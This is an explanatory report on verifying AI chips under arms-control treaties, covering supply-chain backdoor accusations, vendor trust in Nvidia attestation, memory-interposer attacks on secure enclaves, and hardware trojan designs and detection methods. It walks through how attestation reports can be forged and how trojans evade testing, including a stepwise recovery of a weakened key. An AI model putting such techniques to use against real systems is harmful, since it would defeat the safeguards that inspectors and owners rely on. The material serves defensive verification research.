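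British specialists have had better access to Huawei's products than almost any other outsiders, through an evaluation centre that the company funds. The centre's oversight board reported serious and lasting security defects in 2019, but British officials did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. The defects were still a risk, because an attacker can use a mistake as easily as a backdoor. The other main argument against Huawei is that China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to assist intelligence work.

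The US restrictions have kept growing without new public evidence of this kind. In October 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, voted to refuse approval for new devices that contain certain components from Huawei and other listed companies. In March 2026 it extended its list to new models of consumer router made in any foreign country, though it allowed for exemptions. Officials cited intrusions by Chinese hacking groups such as Volt Typhoon. But when the Justice Department disrupted Volt Typhoon's network of hijacked routers in January 2024, it found that most were old models from the American brands Cisco and Netgear. The hackers had not needed a backdoor, because these models no longer received security updates.

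**Port cranes.** The Chinese state-owned company ZPMC built about 80 percent of the ship-to-shore cranes in American ports. Congressional investigators found that some of them had cellular modems that were not in the ports' contracts. Modems can be used for remote maintenance, but they also create a connection that the port does not control, and the fear is that Beijing could track military cargo or stop the cranes in a crisis. The investigators did not show that anyone had done either, ZPMC denied posing a threat, and the American port authorities' association knew of no security breach through a crane. In October 2025 Washington announced a 100 percent tariff on Chinese cranes. In November it suspended the tariff for a year as part of a trade truce. The tariff was formally meant to counter China's dominance in shipbuilding and port equipment, so it is weak evidence of how seriously officials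 took the modems.

**Solar inverters.** Inverters convert the current from solar panels for use in the grid. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts who took apart Chinese-made inverters and batteries had found communication devices, including cellular radios, that the product documents did not mention. Its two sources would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. The Department of Energy said such functions might not be malicious but buyers needed to know about them. The fear is that someone could get past a utility's firewall and switch off many inverters at once. In November 2024 someone in China remotely disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere, apparently in a commercial dispute between two suppliers.

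The crane and inverter cases at least involved a physical object. An undocumented radio is a good reason to reject a device, whatever the radio's purpose, but it does not establish who wanted it there or why.

### The Supermicro report

In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* made a much more specific accusation, that Chinese military operatives had implanted tiny chips on server motherboards during manufacture in China. The American company Supermicro had sold the boards, and the chips supposedly gave Chinese spies access to servers at about 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon.

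Bloomberg cited 17 anonymous sources. As The Intercept recounts, Apple and Amazon flatly denied the story, and Supermicro found no malicious chips, even after hiring another company to do an audit. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw no reason to doubt the denials. Two of the people Bloomberg had quoted by name also expressed scepticism. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021, which Supermicro again rejected.

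Security researchers thought the attack could have worked, but no one has publicly produced one of the implanted chips. That counts heavily against the story, because there were many supposed victims, and an owner can photograph such a chip, X-ray it and pass it to another laboratory.

The signs that China has worked on compromising firmware are better, though less dramatic. The intelligence wiki The Intercept obtained apparently refers to malicious start-up firmware from the Chinese military, which American agencies had discovered by 2012. It also lists firmware from two major suppliers as "compromised", which could mean that spies had altered it or only that it had known weaknesses. The officials who wrote those pages were not trying to persuade the public, so their claims deserve more weight than a press statement, but outsiders cannot examine the evidence behind them.

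### Chinese complaints about Intel and Micron

China has accused American chip companies other than Nvidia too, sometimes without evidence and sometimes with evidence that anyone can check. When the Chinese internet regulator failed Micron's products in May 2023, it cited "relatively serious" security problems but did not describe any. Micron's finance chief said the company did not know what the concerns were. Memory chips are also an odd choice for a spying device, since they store data but have no network connection of their own. The ruling came seven months after the United States imposed sweeping export controls on chips, so retaliation is a plausible explanation. The ruling did lasting damage to Micron's business in China, and Reuters reported in October 2025 that the company planned to stop selling server chips to data centres there.

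The complaint about Intel was more detailed. In October 2024 the Cyber Security Association of China, an industry group with close ties to the government, called for a review of Intel's products and listed several vulnerabilities in its processors. The vulnerabilities were real but already public. Researchers had found them through ordinary security work, and they affected American customers too.

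The association also called the Management Engine, a small separate processor in Intel's chipsets, a backdoor. The processor runs its own firmware independently of the operating system, and the computer's owner cannot fully inspect it. In 2017 the security company Positive Technologies had discovered an undocumented setting that switches off most of the engine. Intel confirmed that it had added the setting for computer makers supplying a US government security programme.

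American officials could get computers with a risky component turned off, while ordinary buyers did not know the option existed. This gives a foreign government fair reason to distrust the component, though it does not show that Intel or the NSA has ever used it for spying. Intel replied that it took product security seriously and would stay in contact with the authorities.

China has continued to act on such suspicions without publishing proof. In January 2026 Reuters reported, again from unnamed sources, that Beijing had told Chinese companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms, over fears that the software could send confidential data abroad.

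### How far the record justifies suspicion

States have used ownership, design and delivery to compromise equipment that others relied on. This history makes a rival's caution reasonable, but it does not establish that any particular accusation is true. Most of the public accusations by Washington and Beijing lack technical proof. Some officials may be withholding evidence to protect their sources, but outsiders cannot tell whether that evidence exists.

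The strongest evidence is mostly about the United States and its allies, because their documents leaked. No comparable set of files from China's Ministry of State Security is public, so the record cannot show which country tampers more.

Documented operations also support the host's fear more than the inspector's. In most of them, a foreign supplier or agency spied on the user of a device, as a host would fear from a verification module. Equipment has less often deceived the people monitoring it, as an inspector would fear. The closest example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 while playing recordings of normal readings to the plant's control systems. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially admitted responsibility.

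## How does a chip's report depend on the company that made it?

When an AI chip attests to the software it is running, its vendor has supplied almost everything an inspector relies on to check that report: the secret key, the certificate for that key, the approved firmware, the list of correct results and the list of cancelled certificates. A dishonest vendor could abuse any of these.

Nvidia offers attestation as part of its confidential computing feature, which shields an area called a trusted execution environment (TEE) from the machine's operator. The usual customer is a company that rents a server and distrusts the cloud operator but trusts the chip vendor. Under an AI treaty, the host would be the operator and the inspector would be in the customer's position, but one of the two states would usually distrust the vendor too.

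Nvidia has not published a full description of the process. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) pieced it together for the H100, a Hopper-generation chip. They intercepted messages between Nvidia's software and the chip, then compared them with the company's patents and white papers.

### From the secret key to the inspector's verdict

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret called the device identity key into fuses on the chip. Each chip has a different key, nobody can change it afterwards, and only one security processor inside the chip can read it. A dishonest vendor could keep a copy, and no inspection could reveal this because copying the key would leave no mark on the chip. Beijing could use copied Huawei keys to sign false evidence of compliance. Washington could use copied Nvidia keys to invent evidence of a violation, or to pose as a chip in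 a Chinese data centre and receive data meant for it.

Nvidia, as the vendor, then signs a certificate stating that the key's public counterpart, which inspectors use to check signatures, belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip. The inspector's software follows a chain of five certificates from the chip up to a root certificate that Nvidia has signed itself. The software uses its own stored copy of the root, so a host with a doctored driver cannot substitute a false one. But Nvidia could certify a modified chip, or even a program that only imitates a chip.

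At start-up, the chip checks signatures in secure boot and also measures its firmware by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the firmware. It combines these measurements with its fused secret to produce a second key, the attestation key, which it uses to sign its report.

A vendor could sign malicious firmware, and the chip would accept it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) notes that some verification functions might need only a firmware or driver update to existing hardware. The vendor could add unwanted functions in the same way. It might also be able to falsify the chip's own records. The H100 already has counters for the operations it performs, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, they are accessible through firmware interfaces, and Nvidia designed them for debugging,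 not to resist tampering.

To get a report, the inspector sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs it together with the measurements. The host cannot reuse an old report, because the old report would contain the wrong number. The random number is the only input that does not come from the vendor, but it does not protect against a vendor that has kept the fused secret. That vendor could compute the attestation key for approved firmware and use it to sign the new number while the real chip runs something else.

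The inspector still needs to know what the measurements should be. Its software reads the version numbers in the report, downloads the matching reference values from an Nvidia service, and compares them with the chip's measurements. If Nvidia had signed malicious firmware, it could publish that firmware's hashes as the correct values, and the chip would pass. Targeting only one country this way would be risky, since inspectors elsewhere could compare their files and notice the difference. It would be safer for Nvidia to ship everyone the same firmware, with a hidden function that only Nvidia knew how to trigger.

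The software also queries an Nvidia service to check whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain, as the company should do after a key leaks. A dishonest vendor could leave a stolen key valid or revoke the certificates of chips that a rival owns. Chips with revoked certificates could still compute but would fail inspection, so a host that had obeyed the treaty would look like a violator. The queries can also reveal which chips someone is checking and when, and Beijing would not want an American company to know that.

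Nvidia's confidential computing also relies on similar protection in the server's main processor, which comes from Intel or AMD. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the customer has to check both an Intel report and an Nvidia one. An inspector would therefore depend on two vendors' keys.

The host keeps some control even when both reports are genuine. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that in servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, the host assigns chips to customers and runs the control software for the network between the chips. An inspector who wanted to know how many chips took part in a training run would probably need further evidence.

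### What outsiders can examine

Nvidia has published the source code of part of its driver and of its attestation tools, so outsiders can see how the software checks signatures and compares measurements. Most of the rest is closed, including the firmware inside the chip. Nvidia's diagrams name the internal security processors but barely explain what each one does. Nvidia attributed attestation to one of these processors in a talk and to another in its patents. Gu and colleagues could not establish exactly how the two divide the work.

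The researchers also scanned about 4.2 million positions in the H100's control registers, the small storage cells that software uses to configure a chip. Confidential mode hides nearly all of them from the host, but 1,042 still returned non-zero values, and no public document explains what each register does. In a separate test, they found that some information about commands passing between the main processor and the AI chip was unencrypted. A malicious host could watch these commands and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them. These weaknesses are not evidence of a backdoor, and the researchers reported them to Nvidia.

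Technical research often assumes that the vendor is honest. *PAL\*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting to properties of large AI models, assumes that Nvidia's H100 is trustworthy and that Intel has built its protections correctly. These assumptions are reasonable for a company renting a server, but a state that distrusts Nvidia would learn little from a scheme that depends on them.

Much less is public about Huawei. Baker and colleagues list it among the companies that have implemented or announced plans for confidential computing on AI chips, but do not say which Huawei has done. If its chips follow the usual pattern, Huawei would sign the firmware, hold the root certificate and publish the reference values.

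### Attacks that do not need the vendor's help

An honest vendor's system can also fail. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's memory and its processor. The affected server chips encrypt the data they store in memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result as long as the key stays the same. An attacker who can observe or redirect the memory traffic can use this to extract secrets.

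A KU Leuven statement about its researchers' work describes the Battering RAM attack. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* covers WireTap, and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises a third attack, which grew out of WireTap. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) compares all three.

| Attack | Access needed | Cost of equipment | Assurance it broke |
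|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical access to an Intel server with DDR4, an older type of memory | Under $1,000 | Attackers could extract an Intel attestation key, so a valid signature no longer proved that a report was genuine. |
| Battering RAM | Limited physical access to the motherboard of an Intel or AMD server with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Attackers could reach protected data, including Intel attestation keys. |
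| TEE.fail | Physical access to a server with newer DDR5 memory, plus control of its operating system | Under $1,000 | Attackers could forge Intel reports using keys from fully updated machines, and extract secret keys from protected software on AMD machines. |

Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for watching memory traffic at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons.

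TEE.fail matters most for AI treaties because it also defeated Nvidia's attestation without breaking an Nvidia key. Once the researchers could forge reports from the Intel processor, they presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. They then ran AI chip workloads without protection and still passed the check. A host could similarly show an inspector a report from a compliant chip while running the forbidden work on another.

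Intel and AMD both exclude such attacks from what they promise to prevent. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. Intel says an optional integrity check on its newer processors gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but it has told the TEE.fail researchers that no update can change the encryption hardware in existing processors. *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) also concludes that the underlying weakness needs a hardware fix. Intel's older consumer chips resisted these attacks because their encryption changed with every write. Chuang and colleagues say Intel gave this up on servers to protect far more memory.

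Most workarounds depend on guarding the machine. Users can require the processor to be in a known, secure data centre, or accept reports only from a list of approved processors. This helps a customer who trusts the cloud company's guards, but under a treaty the host employs the guards and is also the party with a reason to attack the machine. KU Leuven's researchers say the Battering RAM attack can be carried out without leaving a trace, because the attacker never has to open the chip. A tamper-evident enclosure for verification would therefore have to cover the memory and its connections as well as the processor.

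*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, published in May 2026, describes how researchers used software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors, so physical security would not have stopped the attack. They first ran their own code on the chip's security processor, then used flaws in the controls around its fuses to read the secret. AMD's chips derive their report-signing keys from this secret and the firmware version. An attacker who has this secret can sign a report falsely claiming that the chip runs up-to-date firmware. The researchers demonstrated the attack only on Milan, an older generation, so it does not show that AMD's newer processors have the same flaw.

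Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that confidential computing is probably good enough to start verifying commercial AI work. The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have already used it in a trial that kept each party's data private. But Harack would not rely on it to protect state secrets from a great power. The attacks support his caution, since university researchers carried them out on small budgets and a state could spend far more.

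Device security can improve over time. Baker and colleagues quote an earlier study's finding that publicly known ways to bypass an iPhone's secure boot were common in the early to mid-2010s but later worked only on phones whose software was years out of date. However, Apple was defending its phones against outsiders, and better defences of that kind do not protect anyone from the vendor itself.

### Taking authority away from the vendor

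The most direct remedy is to change who approves the firmware. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to revoke the vendor's signing key and transfer its authority to the inspector. A vendor such as Nvidia or Huawei could then no longer change the firmware on its own. But the inspector could approve malicious firmware, so the host would have a new reason to worry unless the two states shared control of approvals.

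The transfer also works only if the chip stops accepting the old key. The first code a chip runs is often stored in read-only memory, which the manufacturer fills during production and no electronic update can change. If that code or the circuit around it accepted a second, undocumented key, the manufacturer would still have access after the transfer.

The states could also revoke the certificates for the chips' original identity keys and have each chip generate a new key after delivery. Any copies the vendor had kept would then be useless. The H100's identity key is permanent, so this would probably require a different chip design. It would also require a circuit that generates unpredictable numbers and does not leak the new key. If that circuit had a flaw like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG, the vendor might be able to work out the new keys too.

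Baker and colleagues propose that the host and inspector create the reference values together. The two sides would simulate the start-up of a compliant chip on hardware that keeps the host's code private, then record the measurements. Neither would have to accept the vendor's list, but both would have to trust the hardware running the simulation, which is the same kind of trust they were trying to establish. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such privacy technology is secure only if the inspector has other grounds for trusting the equipment it runs on.

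Even with correct reference values, the chip has to measure itself accurately. Malicious start-up firmware could run one program and report the hash of another. Baker and colleagues say that to rule this out, inspectors may have to take some chips apart layer by layer and read the memory that holds the firmware. Someone also has to examine what the approved firmware does, because if it contains a backdoor, its hash will still match the reference value.

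A report describes the chip only at the moment the report is made, which is a further problem for treaty monitoring. The host could load approved firmware for the inspection and replace it afterwards. Baker and colleagues suggest random checks that require a quick reply, or a counter that goes up whenever the chip runs without approved firmware. Both depend on the chip's own circuits, unlike an electricity meter outside the chip.

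### Keys that nobody has to put into the chip

Chips can also get their keys from tiny physical differences between transistors, which exist even in chips with the same design. A circuit called a physical unclonable function, or PUF, turns these differences into a fingerprint. The chip can use this fingerprint to recreate the same secret key each time it starts, without storing the key in fuses that an attacker might read with a microscope.

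Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, proposes using physical unclonable functions (PUFs) to create a key that nobody, including the manufacturer, ever knows. A PUF derives the key from tiny physical differences between chips, which the manufacturer cannot predict or control. Changes in temperature and voltage add noise, which the circuit has to correct. PUFs that generate keys are already in wide commercial use. Others, which authenticate a chip by answering a very large number of different challenges, have proved vulnerable to machine learning. Bellemare calls for more research into the security limits of PUFs in general.

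A PUF would make it harder for the vendor to keep a list of keys, but someone still has to read each chip's public key and certify that it came from a genuine device. A malicious circuit could also copy the key as the PUF produced it, or ignore the PUF and use a number the vendor already knew. Some earlier designs assumed that a manufacturer might try to read the key but would otherwise build the chip as specified. Bellemare drops that assumption, so his proposal also needs a published design and a way to image finished chips to check that they match it.

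*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes software that identifies a chip by physical differences that show up as small differences in timing, without a special circuit or a key from the vendor. This could help an inspector notice that a host had swapped one chip for another, but it does not show which firmware the chip is running.

An open-source root of trust would let both states read the design of the part that holds the chip's keys. But Baker and colleagues warn that an inspector would also have to confirm that this part is properly connected to the rest of the chip. Otherwise the vendor could include a working root of trust as a decoy that doesn't control the circuits doing the AI work.

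## How can a backdoor be hidden in a chip?

Neither new keys nor jointly approved firmware would help if the chip contained a hardware trojan, a malicious change to the circuit itself.

### The trigger and the payload

*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) divides a hardware attack into a trigger and a payload. The trigger fires when a rare condition occurs inside the chip, and the payload is the harmful action that follows. Until the trigger fires, the chip works normally and passes its tests.

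A backdoor can be designed to activate only when the chip receives one particular 64-bit number, called the trigger. There are about 18 quintillion possible numbers, so a tester trying a billion a second would need about 585 years to try them all, while the attacker has to send only one. Attestation makes this easy because the inspector gives the chip a supposedly random number to sign. If the inspector's own country had designed the chip, the inspector could send the trigger instead, and the host would see nothing unusual. A host could hide a trigger in the code or data that it runs on its own chips.

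An elaborate trigger is less likely to go off by accident during testing, but it usually needs more circuitry, which makes the trojan easier to see or measure. Some trojans have no trigger and are always active. These can be smaller, but tests are more likely to catch them.

Payloads differ in what they do to the chip's owner or to the people relying on its reports:

- **Leak.** Yang and colleagues describe an early trojan that added about 100 gates to an encryption circuit. (A gate is a small group of transistors that performs one logical operation.) It revealed the secret key through slight changes in the chip's power use.
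- **Shutdown.** A factory could alter transistors so that they wear out early. This is a crude weapon, because the attacker cannot predict exactly when the chip will fail.
- **False result.** A trojan could make a counter skip some of the operations that an AI chip performs, or turn a "fail" into a "pass".
- **Weakened key.** A trojan could make the chip's secret keys easy to guess, but only for someone who knows how it works.

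A host would worry most about leaks and shutdowns, while an inspector would worry most about false results. A weakened key could harm either, depending on who can guess it.

### Where a trojan can enter

Every stage of a chip's production offers a way in, but the later stages leave investigators with more to compare the chip against.

| Where the trojan enters | Who could insert it | What investigators could compare the chip with |
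|---|---|---|
| Original design | The chip designer, or one of its engineers | Earlier versions, if an engineer acted alone; nothing, if the company did it |
| Licensed circuit block | The firm that supplies the block | A written specification, but no honest copy of the block |
| Design software | The software company, or someone who has altered its tools | The engineers' description of the circuit, from before the software processed it |
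| Fabrication | Factory staff, or someone who changes the layout file on its way there | The layout that the designer sent |
| Packaging | A firm that swaps one die for another | The designer's layout and untouched dies |

Many parties have access to a chip even late in production. *ZTEE*, a blog post by the cryptocurrency research group Flashbots, estimates that as many as ten may handle a chip during packaging, testing and other steps before delivery.

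Inserting a trojan at the design stage may also take less skill now. *Automatic Hardware Trojan Insertion using Machine Learning* (2022) presents software that learns from a few known trojans and produces many new ones to fit a given design. The software is meant to give defenders more examples to practise on, but an attacker could use the same approach.

A factory can use a separate mask to put a trojan into only a small share of its chips, as *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes. The factory would not need to know where those chips went, because one later attack could activate all the trojans. Altering only some chips would suit a spy better than a host that wanted to hide a large training run.

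### A trojan that adds no parts

Chipmakers add traces of other elements to silicon to control how it conducts electricity, a process called doping. In *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (2014), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed that an attacker could change the doping of a few existing transistors so that some of the chip's storage cells always held the same value. This change required no extra transistors or wires.

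The main target was a design derived from the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator holds two secret 128-bit numbers, encrypts one with the other using the standard cipher AES, and outputs the 128-bit result. The trojan sets every bit of one secret number and most bits of the other to values the attacker knows. If *n* bits remain free, the attacker needs at most 2^*n* guesses to find an output, instead of 2^128.

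The output still looks random to everyone else, because AES produces very different results from inputs that differ in only a few bits. With 32 free bits, the generator passed every test in NIST's suite for random numbers.

The trojan could also pass the generator's built-in self-test. This test feeds known data through the circuit at each start-up and compares a 32-bit checksum of the output with a stored value. An attacker can use simulation to choose fixed values that produce the right checksum. Intel left the usual test connections out of the generator because they could have weakened its security, so a trojan that passed the self-test would pass all functional testing.

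A second trojan left every output correct. It changed two gates in an encryption circuit so that their power use revealed the key to someone who knew what to look for. Several standard power-analysis attacks worked no better on the altered circuit than on the original, so an evaluator using them would have noticed no difference.

Becker and colleagues tested both trojans in simulation and did not report making an altered chip. They thought a factory could make one, because companies already sell a similar doping technique to stop competitors from copying circuits. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) soon made such doping visible on a real chip, contrary to Becker and colleagues' prediction that microscopes would miss the change.

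### A trigger that stores charge

Yang and colleagues put a trojan called A2 into the OR1200, a simple open-source processor, and had the chips fabricated with 65-nanometre technology.

A2's trigger is a tiny analog circuit that collects a little electric charge each time a chosen wire switches. In normal use, the wire switches so rarely that the charge leaks away. A specially written program can make it switch rapidly, and once the charge passes a threshold, the payload changes a single bit in the processor that records whether a program has full control of the machine. Someone with an ordinary user account could take over the computer by running such a program.

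The trigger can be as small as one gate, and A2 takes up less than 0.08 percent of the chip. A similar trigger built from conventional digital parts needed 91 standard circuit cells. The attack worked on all ten chips tested, at six temperatures between −25°C and 100°C. Five ordinary benchmark programs did not set it off at any of those temperatures.

A2 should also be hard to find by measurement. In simulation, the version of the trigger that drew more power used about half a microwatt, while the processor used more than 6 milliwatts even on standby. The trigger slowed the wire it was attached to by about 1.2 picoseconds, a tiny fraction of the roughly 4-nanosecond clock cycle. The researchers concluded that existing methods based on power, temperature or delay would miss it. However, they only compared their figures with what each method needs and did not try the methods on their chips,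 so there is less evidence that A2 is undetectable than that it works.

The doping trojan adds no gates or wires, but without a sophisticated trigger it has to pass tests while active. A2 stays inactive during tests but adds a gate that an inspector could in principle see. Yang and colleagues expected a trojan like A2 to be even harder to find in a large modern processor, although the processor's duplicate circuits might make the trojan harder to control.

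*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that requires neither adding gates nor changing the doping. Designers assemble chips from a library of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do a simple job. An attacker could swap one cell for another that has a different function but looks almost identical under an electron microscope. In many of these pairs, one cell outputs a 1 where the other outputs a 0. The researchers found such pairs in images of chips from all four manufacturing generations they studied, from 90 down to 28 nanometres, and the problem was markedly worse at 28.

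They used these swaps to design a backdoor for Ibex, a small open-source processor core, that gives an attacker higher privileges. One person with access to the layout file could make the swaps, without help from the rest of the factory. As recently as 2019, *T-TER*, a paper on preventing factory trojans, reported no known stealthy and controllable trojan made by substitution.

### A verification module with a guessable key

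The weakened generator would defeat one remedy for copied keys, which is to have each verification module create a new key after delivery. Suppose the module computes a private signing key from a 128-bit random number and gives the matching public key to the inspector. If all 128 bits are unpredictable, there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible numbers. A computer that tried a billion a second would need around 10^22 years to try them all.

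Now suppose that the designer has built in a trojan like Becker's and only 32 bits are unpredictable. That leaves 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, candidates. The designer can find the private key in three steps:

1. Choose one of the 4.3 billion candidates and compute the 128-bit number that the generator would have produced.
2. Compute the private and public keys that follow from this number.
3. Compare the public key with the one the inspector holds, and try the next candidate if they differ.

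One processor core testing 50,000 candidates a second would get through all 4.3 billion candidates in about a day, and a hundred cores would take about 15 minutes. The designer could also store all the corresponding public keys in a table and use it to look up every module with the same trojan.

The private key lets the designer forge reports, just as a saved copy would. The suspected backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG would have a similar effect, but outsiders noticed that weakness by reading a published standard, and the chip's backdoor would not appear in any standard.

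The trojan might still leave a clue in the form of duplicate keys. If a million modules shared only 4.3 billion possible keys, about 116 pairs would have the same key by chance, whereas sound modules would almost certainly have no duplicates. An inspector could find the duplicates by comparing public keys. But a careful designer would leave 48 bits unpredictable, which would reduce the chance of even one duplicate to well under 1 percent. Guessing a key would then take about 16 hours on 100,000 cores, which a major state could afford.

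### Why attack the module and not the AI chip?

An attacker who wanted to falsify an AI chip's work would have to deal with billions of transistors and constantly changing software. A verification module does a much simpler job, and its conclusions may depend on very few bits. If its result is "pass" or "fail", one wrong bit reverses the finding. A2 shows that a trojan can change one chosen bit in a working processor.

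The module also holds the keys used to sign its reports. An inspector would probably question a strange power reading, but would have little reason to doubt a correctly signed report that everything was in order.

For the host, the module is dangerous because it is allowed to communicate with the inspector. Many spying devices need a hidden radio or network connection to send out what they collect, but a trojan in a verification module could hide a few secret bits at a time in the parts of a digital signature that normally look random. The host itself would then pass the signed message on to the inspector.

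A verification module's small size gives defenders less circuitry to examine. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) argues for the strictest checks on the chips where an attack would do the most harm, because no single technique gives enough protection. A verification module would belong in that group.

### An untrusted factory and an untrusted designer

Like much research on trojans, *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) assumes that every step is trustworthy except those the factory controls. This makes sense for a company such as Nvidia, which knows what it designed and wants to check whether TSMC made it correctly.

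A dishonest factory also works under tight constraints. It receives a finished layout and must work out which wires and storage cells matter. In the attack Yang and colleagues considered, it could not enlarge the chip or move existing parts, so the trojan had to fit into leftover space. The factory also has limited time, since fabrication usually takes about three months and a delay could arouse suspicion. Above all, the designer still has the original layout and can compare it with the finished chip.

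A dishonest designer has none of these problems. It can make room for the trojan, connect it to any part of the chip and write test cases that never set it off. The layout that goes to the factory already contains the trojan, so a perfect match between the finished chip and the layout shows only that the factory followed the design.

Comparing chips with each other does not help either. Engineers often look for trojans by measuring a suspect chip against a "golden chip" that they know to be clean, but no golden chip exists if the designer put the trojan into every chip. Baker and colleagues point out that an inspector who distrusts the designer has to show both that the chip matches the claimed design and that the design itself is free of backdoors.

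Finding a backdoor in a chip's design requires judging what each part is for. Chips contain many legitimate features that give special access, such as test modes and debugging connections. A designer could present a backdoor as one of these features, or claim it was a mistake if somebody found it. The United States would face this problem with a module designed by Huawei, and China with one designed by Nvidia.

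### Evidence from chips in use

Becker and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had reported a hardware trojan in practice. There is still little public evidence of such trojans, and the best-known cases involve hidden access features whose purpose is disputed.

In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University and Christopher Woods reported a backdoor in the ProASIC3, a programmable chip with military uses. They had found undocumented functions that a secret key could unlock. Microsemi, which had bought the chip's American maker, Actel, denied having designed any feature to get around its customers' security, and said that an internal test facility was disabled in the chips it shipped. Some news reports blamed China, but the researchers had no evidence of Chinese involvement.

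Apple faced a similar accusation in 2023, when Russia's security service said it was working with the NSA. Apple denied this. The Russian security company Kaspersky later found that spies had broken into iPhones partly by using undocumented hardware registers in Apple's chips. Kaspersky thought that the registers were probably meant for testing or debugging, or that Apple had included them by mistake, but it could not explain how the attackers had learned to use them.

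The clearest case is a contactless card chip from Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics. In 2024 Philippe Teuwen of the French security company Quarkslab found that the chip accepted a secret key that was the same on every card of that model. Hotels and offices use such cards to open doors, and anyone who knew the key could copy a card after a few minutes' access to it. Other researchers can check this finding on cards they buy themselves. The finding shows that a designer put hidden access into a product on sale, but not whether the company meant it for spying, factory testing or something else.

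None of these cases publicly established that a factory had secretly altered an honest designer's chip. Such attacks may be rare, since a factory caught making one could lose its customers. But few buyers take their chips apart to look for trojans, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no such attacks have happened.

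## Can inspection show that a chip has no backdoor?

Inspection can rule out many hardware trojans, but no published method can show that an advanced chip has no backdoor. The cheaper methods leave the chip working but miss small or inactive changes. Delayering shows far more but destroys the chip, so inspectors can use it only on a sample. Even a perfect image of the silicon does not reveal whether the designer deliberately included a backdoor.

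| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional testing | Wrong outputs | Trojans with rare triggers; leaks that leave the outputs correct | Yes |
| Comparing power and timing | Added circuits that draw noticeable power or slow down signals | Very small trojans; any trojan that the reference chip also contains | Yes |
| Infrared imaging | The size and position of large blocks | Single gates, upper wiring and doping | Yes |
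| X-ray ptychography | Wiring and transistors in three dimensions | Doping; anything outside the small area imaged | In principle, though preparing the sample often ruins it |
| Delayering and electron microscopy | Single gates and wiring; doping, with extra work | Cells that look alike | No |

### Methods that leave the chip working

In functional testing, engineers feed inputs to a chip and compare its outputs with the specification. Factories already do this to find manufacturing faults. Inspectors can also use fuzzing, sending large numbers of random or malformed inputs to provoke unexpected behaviour. A well-chosen test would expose the backdoor that Dorschel and colleagues designed for the Ibex processor, because that backdoor has no trigger and always gives every program full privileges. The researchers say that a stealthier version with a trigger would need many more altered cells.

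Flashbots expects fuzzing and power measurements to catch most trojans that are always active. That may be too optimistic for the part of a chip that generates keys, since the trojan that Becker and colleagues put in a random-number generator was always active, and the generator still passed its tests. Trojans with rare triggers are even harder to catch.

Engineers can also measure a chip's power use and signal delays and compare them with those of a clean chip. Added gates draw a little current even when idle. But clean chips differ slightly from each other, and that variation could hide a trojan as small as A2.

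An inspector could measure a chip and then delayer it. If images of its layers show no trojan, the earlier measurements can serve as a reference for chips that are left intact. This only works if the layout itself contains no backdoor.

**Infrared imaging.** Silicon becomes transparent to light at wavelengths of around 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres, just beyond what people can see. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, used this to photograph chips from behind, through the silicon, while they were still attached to a circuit board. He needed only infrared lamps and a digital camera with its infrared filter removed, whereas an earlier group had used a laser instrument costing roughly a million dollars.

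Each pixel in Huang's sharpest images covered about 1.1 micrometres, which is more than the height of a typical logic gate on a 28-nanometre chip (about 0.8 micrometres). An inspector could therefore count memory blocks and check their size but could not identify single gates. Infrared light does not pass through metal, so the upper wiring also stays hidden.

Huang proposes to combine the images with the chip's self-tests. A trojan that fakes the right answers to a demanding self-test needs extra circuitry, and a large enough addition would be visible in infrared. Flashbots estimates that recognising a 64-bit trigger takes more than 100 gates, which may be enough to see. The method could work against conventional trojans, but A2's trigger is far smaller, and a swap between look-alike cells adds no circuitry. Huang's paper shows pictures of ordinary chips and does not test the method on a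 doctored one.

The method also requires the back of the chip to be exposed. Flashbots points out that this rules out some common protections against tampering, such as an epoxy coating or a tamper-evident mesh. Inspectors would have to photograph a verification module before anyone sealed it, and make sure nobody changed it between the photographing and the sealing.

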